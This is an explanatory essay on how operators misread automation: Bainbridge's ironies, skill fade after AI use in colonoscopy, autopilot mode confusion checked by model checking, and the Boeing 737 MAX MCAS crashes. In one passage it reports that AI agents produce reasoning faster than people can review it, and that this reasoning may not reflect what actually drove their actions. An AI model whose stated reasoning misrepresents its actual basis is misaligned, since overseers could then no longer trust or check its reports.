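# Why operators misread the AI they share control with, and what that costs when time is short

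## People and machines as one control system

Aircraft, power stations, hospitals and military command posts all depend on people and machines working together. The machine measures, calculates, recommends or acts, and a person supervises it, weighs its advice or takes over from it. Cognitive systems engineering, the field that studies this work, developed in the early 1980s, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station led researchers to ask how trained staff could be so confused about the state of their plant. Its central idea is that people and machines form one system, which can fail even when neither part has malfunctioned.

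Suppose a tank supplies water to a cooling pump, and an automatic controller keeps the water level constant by adjusting a feed valve. A pipe starts to leak, slowly at first. The controller opens the valve a little further each minute, so the level stays the same, and the operator finds it normal at each routine check. After twenty minutes the valve is fully open and the level begins to fall. An alarm sounds ten minutes later, and ten minutes after that the pump runs dry. The plant loses its cooling even though the controller worked as designed and the operator followed procedure. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper that much of the field still draws on, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it, so that the trend becomes visible only once it is past controlling.

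### The pair as the unit

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods founded the field with their 1983 paper *Cognitive systems engineering* (reprinted 1999), which proposed a new way to analyse complex man-machine systems. Earlier work had treated these systems mainly at the physical and physiological level. Woods's *Cognitive Technologies* (1985) gives their definition of a joint cognitive system as a "single, integrated system composed of both human and artificial cognitive systems". By 2005 the two had broadened it. Bade's review *Cognitive systems* (2008) quotes their later book, which defines a cognitive system as anything that can "modify its behaviour on the basis of experience" to achieve "anti-entropic" ends, or roughly, to keep things in order against disturbance. Such a system is joint because its parts produce the result together, which is called co-agency. How they pass messages across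 a screen matters less. On this definition a whole organisation can count as one joint system.

Treating the person and machine as one system changes what counts as success. Woods was writing about expert systems, the 1980s programs that offered professionals diagnoses and other solutions. Their developers asked whether the program was usually correct, and when doctors ignored it, they saw the doctors as the problem. Woods asked whether doctor and program together did better than either could alone. They can easily do worse than the program alone. He cited models in which a person makes decisions using an automatic alarm. In these models, the alarm's value as evidence drops quickly if it is biased towards or against sounding, even when its detector is sensitive. He also saw a problem with the usual division of labour, in which the person is responsible for the outcome but in practice can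 only accept or reject what the machine offers. The person may then end up rejecting everything or nothing.

### What an operator can know

An operator is a person who shares control with a machine or is responsible for what it does, such as a pilot, nurse, air traffic controller or intelligence analyst. Operators have a mental model of the machine, which they use to predict what it will do and when it will be wrong. Bade recounts that Hollnagel rejected mental models as a basis for research on error because he distrusted treating the mind as an information processor separate from its surroundings. That objection does not rule out the modest sense of the term used here, since anyone can ask a person what they predict a machine will do. The 2005 book itself warns that designers and users may have completely different ideas of how a device works.

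Any such picture includes the machine's mode, which determines how the machine responds to a given input or situation. In automatic mode, the tank controller opens the valve when the level falls; in manual mode, the valve stays where it is until somebody turns it. Mode confusion occurs when an operator acts as if the machine were in a different mode.

Situation awareness is an operator's understanding of the current moment, whereas a mental model is a lasting picture of the system. The engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels. At the tank, an operator would perceive that the valve is open wider than usual, comprehend that water is escaping somewhere, and project that the valve will soon reach its limit. Reliance is how far an operator's decision follows the machine's advice, whether or not the advice is right. Automation bias is a faulty form of reliance in which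 an operator tends to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

An operator may not know what a machine is doing, why it is doing it, or when it will be wrong, and can have one of these gaps without the others. The tank operator did not know what the controller was doing. A dial for the valve would have shown this, but not why the valve was moving. Woods quotes a 1984 account of chip designers whose layout program did nearly the whole job but left five wires unconnected. The engineer could see what the program had done, but not why it had put the parts where it did, and had to rethink the whole problem. An operator can also know when a machine will be wrong without understanding how it works. For example, an experienced operator may have learned that a certain sensor misreads in frost without knowing the physics.

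An operator who has to accept or reject advice most needs to know when the machine is likely to be wrong. Suppose the machine is right in 90 cases out of 100, and the operator's own judgement is right in 70 out of 100, whether or not the machine has erred. An operator who cannot tell good advice from bad and overrides 20 cases more or less at random will discard 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones. The operator will get 14 of those 20 cases right, so the pair will get 86 right overall. Another operator, no better at the task, overrides 8 of the machine's 10 errors and only 5 of its correct answers. That pair gets about 94 right. Woods described the difference with two quantities from signal detection theory, namely how well a person separates right advice from wrong and how much evidence they need before they reject it. He added that very little was known about what affects people's performance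 at this kind of filtering.

### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge's argument explains why operators tend to lack knowledge where they need it. Designers automate the tasks they can specify, often because they consider people unreliable. The operator is left with the tasks they could not automate, and must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Monitoring and taking over both require abilities that operators gradually lose under this arrangement.

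Operators need skill to take over a process, and that skill fades without use. A practised operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions. Someone who has only watched for months may overshoot, set the process swinging, and then be unable to tell whether the fault or their own actions caused the swings. Knowledge fades too, because people easily recall what they use often, and they acquire this sort of knowledge by acting and seeing what happens. Yet operators take over when something has gone wrong, so an operator who is out of practice faces a harder job than the practised one used to. They must also work out what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must step in at once doesn't have that time and acts on minimal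 information.

Watching the automation is hardly easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments published in 1950 to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator, but someone must still notice if the alarm fails. People also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when it decides faster, and on more factors, than they can. The operator can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable, and it is unclear what standard to use if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. Bainbridge concluded that automation can remove the easy parts of a job and make the hard parts harder, and that the most successful systems, which seldom need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

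This argument describes tendencies. It does not show that hand control would be safer overall, and Bainbridge did not claim that. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that run their course within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. She also did not claim that automation always makes people think less. In one study she cites, pilots reported planning less deeply under autopilot in abnormal environmental conditions but more deeply in aircraft emergencies, presumably because the autopilot freed them to think. She recommended some hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, simulator practice, though she recognised that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies her term "irony" to the human factors profession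 itself, whose standard remedies (training, procedures, design and more automation) can also make the problem worse.

### Does the skill really fade?

The evidence in medicine is thin. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors' unaided performance declines after they have worked with AI. Budzyń and colleagues published it in a Lancet journal in 2025. They studied colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced AI software that marks suspicious spots on the video during the procedure. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before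 and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding one were about a third lower (odds ratio 0.69).

That is a large drop on a measure that matters to patients. But the study compared periods before and after in one country, without randomisation, and the season or the mix of patients may have changed between them. The mix is a particular worry because once a clinic has the software, the patients it examines without it may not be typical.

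A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the software was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They measured the share of procedures that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3%. After adjustment, that final share was no different from their starting one.

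The two results may both be right. The Norwegian count leaves out the smallest polyps, where a lapse of attention might show first. Its experienced doctors also found no more with the software than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill. The confidence interval for those doctors (odds ratio 0.76 to 1.12) still allows a moderate decline. Skill loss after AI use is possible but not established, with one study supporting it.

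Two position papers from 2026 go further than either study. In *Position*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue that people who delegate their reasoning to AI can understand less and less of a task even as their performance improves. Below a minimum level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, a person still approves decisions but could not recover from an anomaly. They distinguish this from automation bias, because someone who defers very little today may still lose the ability to reconstruct what a system did. They argue that better AI does not remove the danger, since people have fewer chances to learn when failures are rare. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They report that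 users who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Bainbridge's reasoning and some early data support the claim of a gradual loss. There is less support for the claim of a threshold, which Lin and colleagues illustrate with a schematic curve rather than measurements from any occupation. The difference matters because a sudden collapse, unlike a gradual decline, would come without warning.

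### The time budget

How much a poor picture of the machine costs depends on the clock. An operator can still change the outcome only if

**time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time available**

where the time available runs from the first warning to the moment when nothing helps any more.

Suppose the tank normally holds 6,000 litres and has a leak that grows by 10 litres a minute every minute. The feed valve can add at most 200 litres a minute to its usual flow. The alarm sounds when the level falls to 5,500 litres, and the pump runs dry at 4,000. Under automatic control, the valve keeps pace with the leak for 20 minutes, the alarm sounds at minute 30 and the pump runs dry at minute 40, so the operator has 10 minutes to respond. If an operator works the valve by hand instead, the level falls from the start and the alarm sounds at minute 10. The operator then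 opens the valve fully. The pump would still run dry at minute 40, but this operator has 30 minutes to find the leak and shut it off. The leak is the same in both cases, but the automatic controller uses up the valve's spare capacity before anyone knows it is needed.

Understanding the problem also takes longer. Suppose the operator at the hand valve needs one minute to notice a problem, three to understand it, one to decide and three to act, for a total of eight. The operator supervising the controller must first work out whether the sensor, the controller or the pipework is at fault, so understanding takes seven minutes instead of three and the total rises to twelve. Either operator could respond in time with thirty minutes' warning, but with ten minutes only the one at the hand valve could. In this example, the plant fails only when the machine is opaque and the warning is late.

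The sum also helps to test explanations of real accidents. Noticing, deciding and acting took five minutes here. If only four had been available, the operator could not have saved the pump even with perfect understanding, and lack of time alone would explain the failure. Automation does not have to shorten the warning. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also monitor the variables they control for unusual movements, and an alarm on the creeping valve would have given the operator most of the forty minutes.

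Shortage of time also changes how people work. Hollnagel's contextual control model, published in 1993, sorts this into four control modes. (A control mode describes the conduct of people, or of the whole joint system, and not a state of the machine.) Lindbom, Bergström and Henriqson (2012), in *How to assess team performance in terms of control*, reproduce the scheme from the 2005 book:

| Control mode | Goals | Time, as people feel it | Choice of next action |
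|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Several | Abundant | Models and predictions |
| Tactical | Several, but limited | Adequate | Plans and experience |
| Opportunistic | One or two, competing | Just adequate | Habit and association |
| Scrambled | One, perhaps irrelevant to the task | Inadequate | Random |

The last column relates the scheme to the operator's understanding of the machine. Strategic control relies on models and predictions, so an operator without a usable model of the machine can hardly exercise it, however much time there is. When time is also short, the operator falls back on habit, and habits formed while the automation worked may not suit a situation in which it has failed. Loss of control can also make itself worse. Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues explain in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model* that a wrong action by someone already in scrambled control uses up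 more of the remaining time and moves the goal further away, while a right one makes time seem to expand again.

Stanton and colleagues had 24 teams of four run a simulated gas network for about an hour each and classified every minute of the recordings by control mode. Of 280 changes of mode, all but five were to an adjacent mode on the scale. Teams entered scrambled control 47 times and left it 45 times, so they could usually recover from it, at least in a simulator and with participants who were mostly students.

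Feigh, Pritchett and colleagues ran a smaller experiment, reported in *Decision Making During an Airline Rescheduling Task*, in which 16 students had 3, 8, 13 or 18 minutes to repair a disrupted flight schedule. The students rated their control lower with three minutes than with 13 or 18, but the ratings did not rise steadily with time. Some of the poorer solutions came from students who reported tactical control when they had only three minutes. Careful planning is a mistake when there is no time to finish it, so an operator can do badly by misjudging the time available as well as by having too little.

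### Three kinds of machine

How much an operator could know about a machine's behaviour, even with unlimited time, depends on where that behaviour comes from. Programmed automation follows written rules, so the code or manual can explain what it did, and the difficulty is remembering the explanation when it is needed. A learned model takes its behaviour from statistical patterns in training data, and *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) points out that its success depends on those patterns holding in future conditions. Its operator may know how often it was right on past cases but get no signal that the current case is unlike them. Many learned models give the same output every time for the same input, so Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, goes a little too far in contrasting the deterministic output of older machines with the "unpredictable"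 behaviour of AI. But the operator still has no rule short enough to predict a learned model's output by. Language models, which are learned models too, produce open-ended text or whole chains of actions, often with no single right answer to check against. They also produce a written chain of thought that looks like an explanation, but Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent can produce such material faster than people can review it, and that the reasoning may not reflect what actually drove the action.

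## Autopilot modes and the pilot's picture of them

An airliner's autopilot is programmed to always give the same result for the same input in the same state. Yet when airlines introduced automated cockpits in the 1980s, the human factors researcher Earl Wiener heard pilots ask what the system was doing, why it was doing that and what it would do next. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, added a fourth question: how the crew had got into that mode.

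### How the mode changes by itself

In these cockpits, a computer called the flight management system can fly the aircraft at several levels of automation. At the highest level, the pilots type in a route with its altitudes and speeds, and the computer follows it. When they need a quick change, they dial a single target, such as a heading or a rate of climb, into a panel and press the button for the matching mode. The flight displays show abbreviations for the active modes.

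Pilots can change the autopilot's mode by pressing a button, but the system also changes mode on its own. It does this when the aircraft reaches a target, such as when it levels off at a chosen altitude, or to keep the aircraft within safe limits. On the Boeing 737-300, for example, vertical speed mode holds the rate of climb the pilot has selected. If the climb is so steep that the airspeed leaves its target range, the system automatically switches to another mode, and the rate of climb may change sharply.

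The same action can also have different effects at different moments. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990 after entering a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the autopilot ignores any altitude limits programmed earlier. Pilots could enter this mode in three ways. Two involved pulling a knob, and the third was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did this without realising how close he was to the target, so he had no reason to expect a mode change or look for one. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

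An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something its operators did not expect, or fails to do something they did. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) reports that crews usually discover the mismatch from the movement of the aircraft, not from the mode display. By then the aircraft may have flown past the point where it should have started descending. Surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the operators have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and the displays give weak feedback. Pilots notice and correct most surprises before they cause harm.

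### What pilots could predict

Sarter and Woods first sent a survey to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline and received 135 replies. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded, and 25 concerned automatic descents whose calculated path the pilot could not picture. In one case, the aircraft stayed level past the point where its descent should have begun, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. The crew eventually realized that they had never corrected the cruising altitude in the computer after air traffic control stopped their climb at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. Because Sarter and Woods asked for surprises and most pilots did not reply, the survey shows what kinds of trouble occur but not how often.

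The researchers then built a simulator flight around these problems. Twenty airline pilots each flew for about an hour from Los Angeles towards San Francisco in a 737-300 training device. Fourteen had experience flying this aircraft, and six were finishing their conversion training. An instructor played the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the pilot did and asked questions when the workload was low.

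| Situation | What the pilot needed to know | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots | The automatic throttle will push the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it | 4 disconnected it at once, 16 left this step out |
| Climbing too steeply in vertical speed mode | The system will change mode to protect the airspeed | 11 could not say what would happen |
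| Watching the mode display during takeoff | Two indications matter most | 5 expected both, 12 expected one, 3 expected neither |
| Preparing to break off a landing | Go-around mode becomes available below 2,000 feet | 5 knew the height |
| Leaving approach mode late in the descent | Three methods work | 3 knew all three, 3 knew two, 7 knew none, 7 mixed working methods with useless ones |

(The report's discussion says that 14 pilots, not 7, named a useless way to leave approach mode.)

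Three of the 16 pilots who forgot the automatic throttle could explain afterwards how it worked. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, which a person can recite but does not apply when it is needed. Displays also made changes easy to miss. During the final descent, the researchers cut the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that some symbols disappeared, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at it.

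Poor training explains part of this. Five of the six trainees at least once entered a new target and forgot to engage a mode that would act on it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But five of the experienced pilots could not predict the change that protects airspeed, and five engaged approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. Fewer than six of the twenty pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, so the group was not generally weak. However, the scenario deliberately tested known weak spots, and many of the answers came from questions asked in quiet moments, so the figures measure gaps in pilots' knowledge rather than an error rate for ordinary flights.

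### Running two models on the same events

An experiment with twenty pilots can reveal a surprise only if somebody happens to set it up. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a way to search the design itself for surprises by describing both the machine and the user's picture of it as state machines. A state machine is a list of states and the events that lead from one state to another. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues describe the user's picture as a simplification that is built from what the displays, manuals and training provide and can decay with time, fatigue and stress.

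The analyst also has to say which differences matter for the task. A pilot climbing to 5,000 feet needs to know whether the aircraft will stop there, and may not care which of two modes brings it to a stop. Let *m* be a state of the machine and *u* a state of the user's model. Let *f(m)* be the outcome the machine will produce, and *g(u)* the outcome the user expects. Both models start from matching states and receive the same events. The user's model is adequate if

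***f(m) = g(u)* for every pair (*m*, *u*) that any sequence of events can reach.**

Any reachable pair that breaks this equation could surprise the user, and the events leading to it give designers a scenario to study. Degani and Heymann also looked for relevant changes the machine could make that were missing from the user's model, and for changes in the model that the machine would not make.

The computer scientist John Rushby automated a similar search with model checking, a technique that hardware engineers use to explore every state a design can reach. Test pilots behave more like real pilots than any state machine does, but they can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, argued that exploring all of a simplified model generally finds more problems than exploring part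 of the real system. To represent the pilot's understanding, he needed only to write down a plausible picture of the system, such as one a training manual might give.

### The level-off that disappeared

Rushby took his example from the NASA researcher Everett Palmer. In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators, and the researchers observed five cases of an aircraft straying from its assigned altitude. In the case Rushby used, the crew had levelled at 2,100 feet after a missed approach and been cleared to climb to 5,000.

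The captain set 5,000 feet in the altitude window, which armed altitude capture, the function that stops a climb at the chosen height. He selected vertical speed mode at about 2,000 feet a minute and, passing 4,000 feet, changed to a mode that climbs at a constant airspeed. Capture stayed armed. Three seconds later the autopilot switched by itself to a levelling mode, shown as ALT CAP, which flies a smooth curve into level flight. The display that had shown capture as armed went blank. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet still climbing fast, and he remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed altitude hold, and the aircraft levelled at about 5,500 feet.

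But capture had armed. The autopilot disarmed it on entering the levelling mode, because that mode was now levelling the aircraft. The captain then turned the wheel, which took the autopilot out of the levelling mode and left nothing to stop the climb. He had changed the climb mode three seconds earlier without this effect.

Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, drew the autopilot as a machine with four states and the pilot's picture as one with three. The rules they needed are these, in slightly plainer words:

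| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot presses the capture button | Switches between unlimited climb and armed climb | Switches between no limit and limit set |
| Aircraft nears the chosen altitude | Armed climb becomes levelling | No change |
| Aircraft reaches the chosen altitude | Armed climb or levelling becomes hold | Limit set becomes hold |
| Pilot selects altitude hold | Any climbing or levelling state becomes hold | Either climbing state becomes hold |
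| Pilot selects vertical speed or airspeed mode | **Levelling becomes unlimited climb**; either climbing state stays as it is | Either climbing state stays as it is |

The pilot's model has no levelling state. That alone is no fault, since a pilot could know that the levelling mode exists and reasonably regard it as the way the autopilot carries out a capture. To find out whether the omission matters, start both models in a climb with no limit and give them the events of Palmer's case:

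| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's model | Will the climb stop at 5,000 feet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Unlimited climb | No limit | Both: no |
| Pilot arms capture | Armed climb | Limit set | Both: yes |
| Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Levelling | Limit set | Both: yes |
| Pilot turns the vertical speed wheel | Unlimited climb | Limit set | **Autopilot: no. Pilot: yes** |

The two models give the same answer to the question that matters until the last step, even though one step earlier the autopilot had already moved to a state that the pilot's model lacks. Rushby's program found this sequence in 0.24 seconds on an ordinary late-1990s computer.

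In *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, an outline of the incident, the pilot checks the altimeter, the vertical speed indicator and the mode display before reaching for the wheel. The mode changed while his hand was moving. Nobody could have read the new display in a tenth of a second, so more careful monitoring would not have prevented the action. After that, the aircraft still had about 900 feet to climb, which takes about 13 seconds at 4,000 feet a minute. That was enough time to check the display again and rearm the capture, but only a pilot who knew that the wheel could cancel the capture would have had a reason to check.

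### Changing the machine to fit the pilot

Palmer and the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson proposed changing the autopilot so that capture would stay armed until the aircraft had reached its altitude. Training could instead teach pilots about the fourth state, but they would then have to keep track of a change that the autopilot makes by itself, often at a busy moment, and that the display shows mainly by removing a word.

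Rushby ran Leveson and Palmer's repair through the same search and found a new surprise. Under the revised rules, altitude hold disarmed capture. A pilot who paused halfway up and then resumed the climb would still expect the aircraft to stop at 5,000 feet, but it would keep climbing. Leveson and Palmer had examined their design by hand and had not reported this problem, though they had warned that the repair might conflict with other goals. Rushby changed the rules so that altitude hold would suspend capture without disarming it. The next search showed that if a pilot pressed the capture button again during levelling, capture would disarm but the aircraft would continue to level off. He then made both the autopilot and the pilot's model ignore the button during levelling. The program searched all seven reachable states and found no disagreement between the two.

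The pilot's model therefore needed one addition, that the capture button does nothing while the aircraft is levelling off. For changes of climb mode, such as the captain's turn of the wheel, levelling could still be modelled as part of an armed capture, and the resulting prediction was right for the repaired autopilot. A simplified picture can be adequate if it never mispredicts what matters for the task, and a computer can check this. The check also supports a different view of responsibility from an accident report that blames the pilot, because the captain's expectation was reasonable and a different set of rules would have made it correct.

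Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that flips the pilot's belief about whether capture is armed, and the program found many errors. He then added a light showing whether capture was armed and assumed that the pilot would check it before every action. With the repaired rules, no pilot action led to a surprise. But his model treats looking at the light and pressing the button as a single step, and in Palmer's case the mode changed between the two, so with the original rules a light would not have prevented the captain's mistake. The repaired rules make the timing of the captain's action harmless, because the approach to the target altitude no longer disarms anything.

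### What the proof leaves out

A successful check covers every sequence of events in the model, and nothing outside it. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, describes such a proof as one about an "appropriately scaled model" of a system. Rushby said he had no idea whether his rules matched the real MD-88 autopilot. He also left out speeds and climb rates, so his proof shows that capture stays in force, but not that an aircraft climbing at 4,000 feet a minute has enough height left to level off. Engineers can examine such questions in simulation. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the two methods to look for automation surprises early in design.

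Rushby acknowledged that his method cannot detect problems that arise because an operator fails to recall the right mental model or has too much to attend to. The three pilots who forgot to disconnect the automatic throttle would have passed a check of this kind, because they could correctly explain how it worked.

Even so, the method can help an accident inquiry distinguish a design problem from other causes of operator error, which are easily confused. If the design contradicts a reasonable picture of how it works, closer attention from operators won't remove the contradiction. If the check finds no contradiction and operators still make mistakes, workload, training and the displays become the more likely causes.

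### Learned models

A deterministic machine can seem random to someone who cannot see which state it is in. Barshi and colleagues found this on the Boeing 737 MAX, where pulling back on the control column stopped one automatic system from pushing the nose down but not another. A learned model can also seem random, even if it always gives the same output for a given input, because two cases that look alike to the operator may differ in a detail that changes the output.

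The proof is harder to apply to a learned model. Rushby could reduce every possible altitude to a few events, such as "near the target" and "at the target", because the rules in his model used no other information about height. A learned model has no written rule guaranteeing that it will treat alike all the cases an operator would group together, such as clear X-rays of adult chests. The analyst can still write down the operator's picture, but has no short list of machine states to compare it with.

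Testing is a weaker substitute. Suppose an operator's rule of thumb correctly predicts what a learned model does in all of 1,000 randomly chosen cases. The operator can then be 95% confident that the rule fails in fewer than about 3 cases in 1,000, provided that future cases come from the same mix. But the remaining failures may all occur in one rare situation. Palmer's surprise was like this. It happened only if the pilot acted during the few seconds of levelling, so random trials would seldom have produced it.

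An engineer can also train a small, readable model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the learned one, and then check the tree exhaustively. The resulting proof applies only to the tree. If the tree matches the original in 98% of test cases, the proof does not cover the other 2%, which may include the unusual cases in which an operator most needs a warning. A larger tree may match more closely, but it soon becomes too large to remember. Rushby suggested measuring a design by the simplest mental model that can keep track of it, and treating the design as too complex to operate reliably if that model needs many states. Many learned models would probably fail this test, at least if the operator had to predict every output.

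The method is more useful for the ordinary software around a learned model. Written rules often determine when the learned part is active, which actions it may take without approval and when a person takes over. These rules define modes in the same sense as an autopilot's, and an analyst can check them without knowing how the learned part works. Rushby let his models do more than a real aircraft could, such as approach the same altitude several times in succession. If a check finds no surprises with this extra behaviour allowed, removing the behaviour will not introduce any. An analyst can likewise assume that the learned part may produce any output at any moment, and check whether the operator's picture of the surrounding limits still holds.

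If a learned model, instead of the captain, chose the climb mode and rate of climb in the repaired autopilot, the proof would still hold, because it allows any climb mode at any time and ignores the rate. The pilot could rely on capture staying armed until 5,000 feet, even without being able to predict how the aircraft would climb there. Engineers would still have to show by simulation that the aircraft could level off in time from the steepest climb the model might choose.

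## The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

The captain in Palmer's case knew his autopilot but had one of its rules wrong, whereas most Boeing 737 MAX pilots had never heard of the software central to the aircraft's two fatal accidents. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

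The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It was programmed automation, not AI, and its main rules were brief. This was also not ordinary mode confusion, because pilots did not know the system was there.

### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing's tests showed that the engines pushed the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing, was already high. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls. Boeing designed MCAS to push the nose back down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots trim the plane by adjusting the same surface with switches on the control wheel, so that they don't have to constantly push or pull the control column.

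The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS became active when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted and the angle of attack read above a threshold. It then followed these rules:

1. Move the stabiliser nose-down.
2. If the angle of attack falls below the threshold, move the stabiliser back.
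3. If the pilot uses the trim switches, stop.
4. If the angle still reads high five seconds later, start again from wherever the stabiliser now is.

Boeing wrote the last rule assuming that pilots would always trim the aircraft fully back to neutral. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on each flight. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, the second rule never applied and the cycle could continue indefinitely. On the Lion Air aircraft, the left sensor, fitted the day before, read about 20 degrees higher than the right. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after liftoff, 59.2 degrees above the right.

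### How fast the margin shrank

The Air Current's *What is the Boeing 737 Max Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System?* gives the trim rate as 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees per activation, so one full movement took about 9.3 seconds. If a pilot only tapped the trim switch and let MCAS start again, MCAS moved the stabiliser 5 degrees in about 24 seconds, including the pause between the two movements. When MCAS first acted on the Lion Air aircraft, the stabiliser was about 6 degrees from fully nose-down. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became "too heavy" to move after two uncorrected activations.

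Pilots could reverse the movement, but only more slowly. In one exchange on the Lion Air flight, MCAS moved the stabiliser by 1.5 degrees in six seconds, and the captain needed eight seconds on the switch to move it back by 1.6. His rate was about 0.20 degrees a second. To avoid losing ground, a pilot had to satisfy

**0.20 × seconds of pilot trim ≥ 0.27 × seconds of MCAS trim**

or about four seconds on the switch for every three that MCAS had run. The captain roughly managed this for more than five minutes and some twenty activations. About a minute before the crash, he asked the first officer to take the controls. The flight recorder captured what followed:

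| Seconds before the recording ended | Automatic nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim | Degrees left after the automatic movement | Pull on his column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 | – |
| 39 | 3 s | 5 s | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 11 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 | 93 lb |

The automatic trim ran for 23 seconds in all. Countering it required about 31 seconds on the trim switch, but the first officer used the switch for 10. The captain had apparently found by feel how long to press. He could have told the first officer how much trim the aircraft needed, but he could not explain what he was working against because the pilots' manuals and training did not mention MCAS.

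### Four seconds

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted MCAS movement, trim away the heavy forces at once and follow a memorised procedure if necessary. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) puts the assumed response time at four seconds, in line with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing checked the assessment in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate a failed sensor, so the test pilots felt the column grow heavy and saw the trim wheel turn without any of the other alarms that a failed sensor causes.

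Based on this assumption about human reaction time, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", the second-lowest of four levels. That level did not require a second sensor, so the assumption influenced how many sensors the system used.

A late design change made the assumption about pilot reaction time matter more. MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, which takes just over two seconds at the later trim rate. A pilot who reacted in four seconds would therefore have faced the same small movement as one who took ten. In March 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that MCAS could also work at low speed. A pilot who reacted in four seconds would now stop the movement at 1.1 degrees, while one who took ten would face the full 2.5. Boeing repeated its simulator evaluation and left the hazard class unchanged.

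Boeing already had some evidence that pilots could respond slowly. In a 2012 simulator session, one test pilot, helped by a colleague, dealt with runaway trim in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked whether Boeing should assume that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA.

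That test involved a tightening turn in which the pilot could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding, so ten seconds was not the deadline in either accident. The three flights with a faulty sensor are better evidence about ordinary crews. They were the two that crashed and the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which landed safely. The first automatic movement lasted ten seconds on both Lion Air flights and nine on the Ethiopian one, so no crew stopped it within four seconds. An international review cited by the Committee found no studies that supported the FAA's guidance on reaction times.

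### What the crews faced

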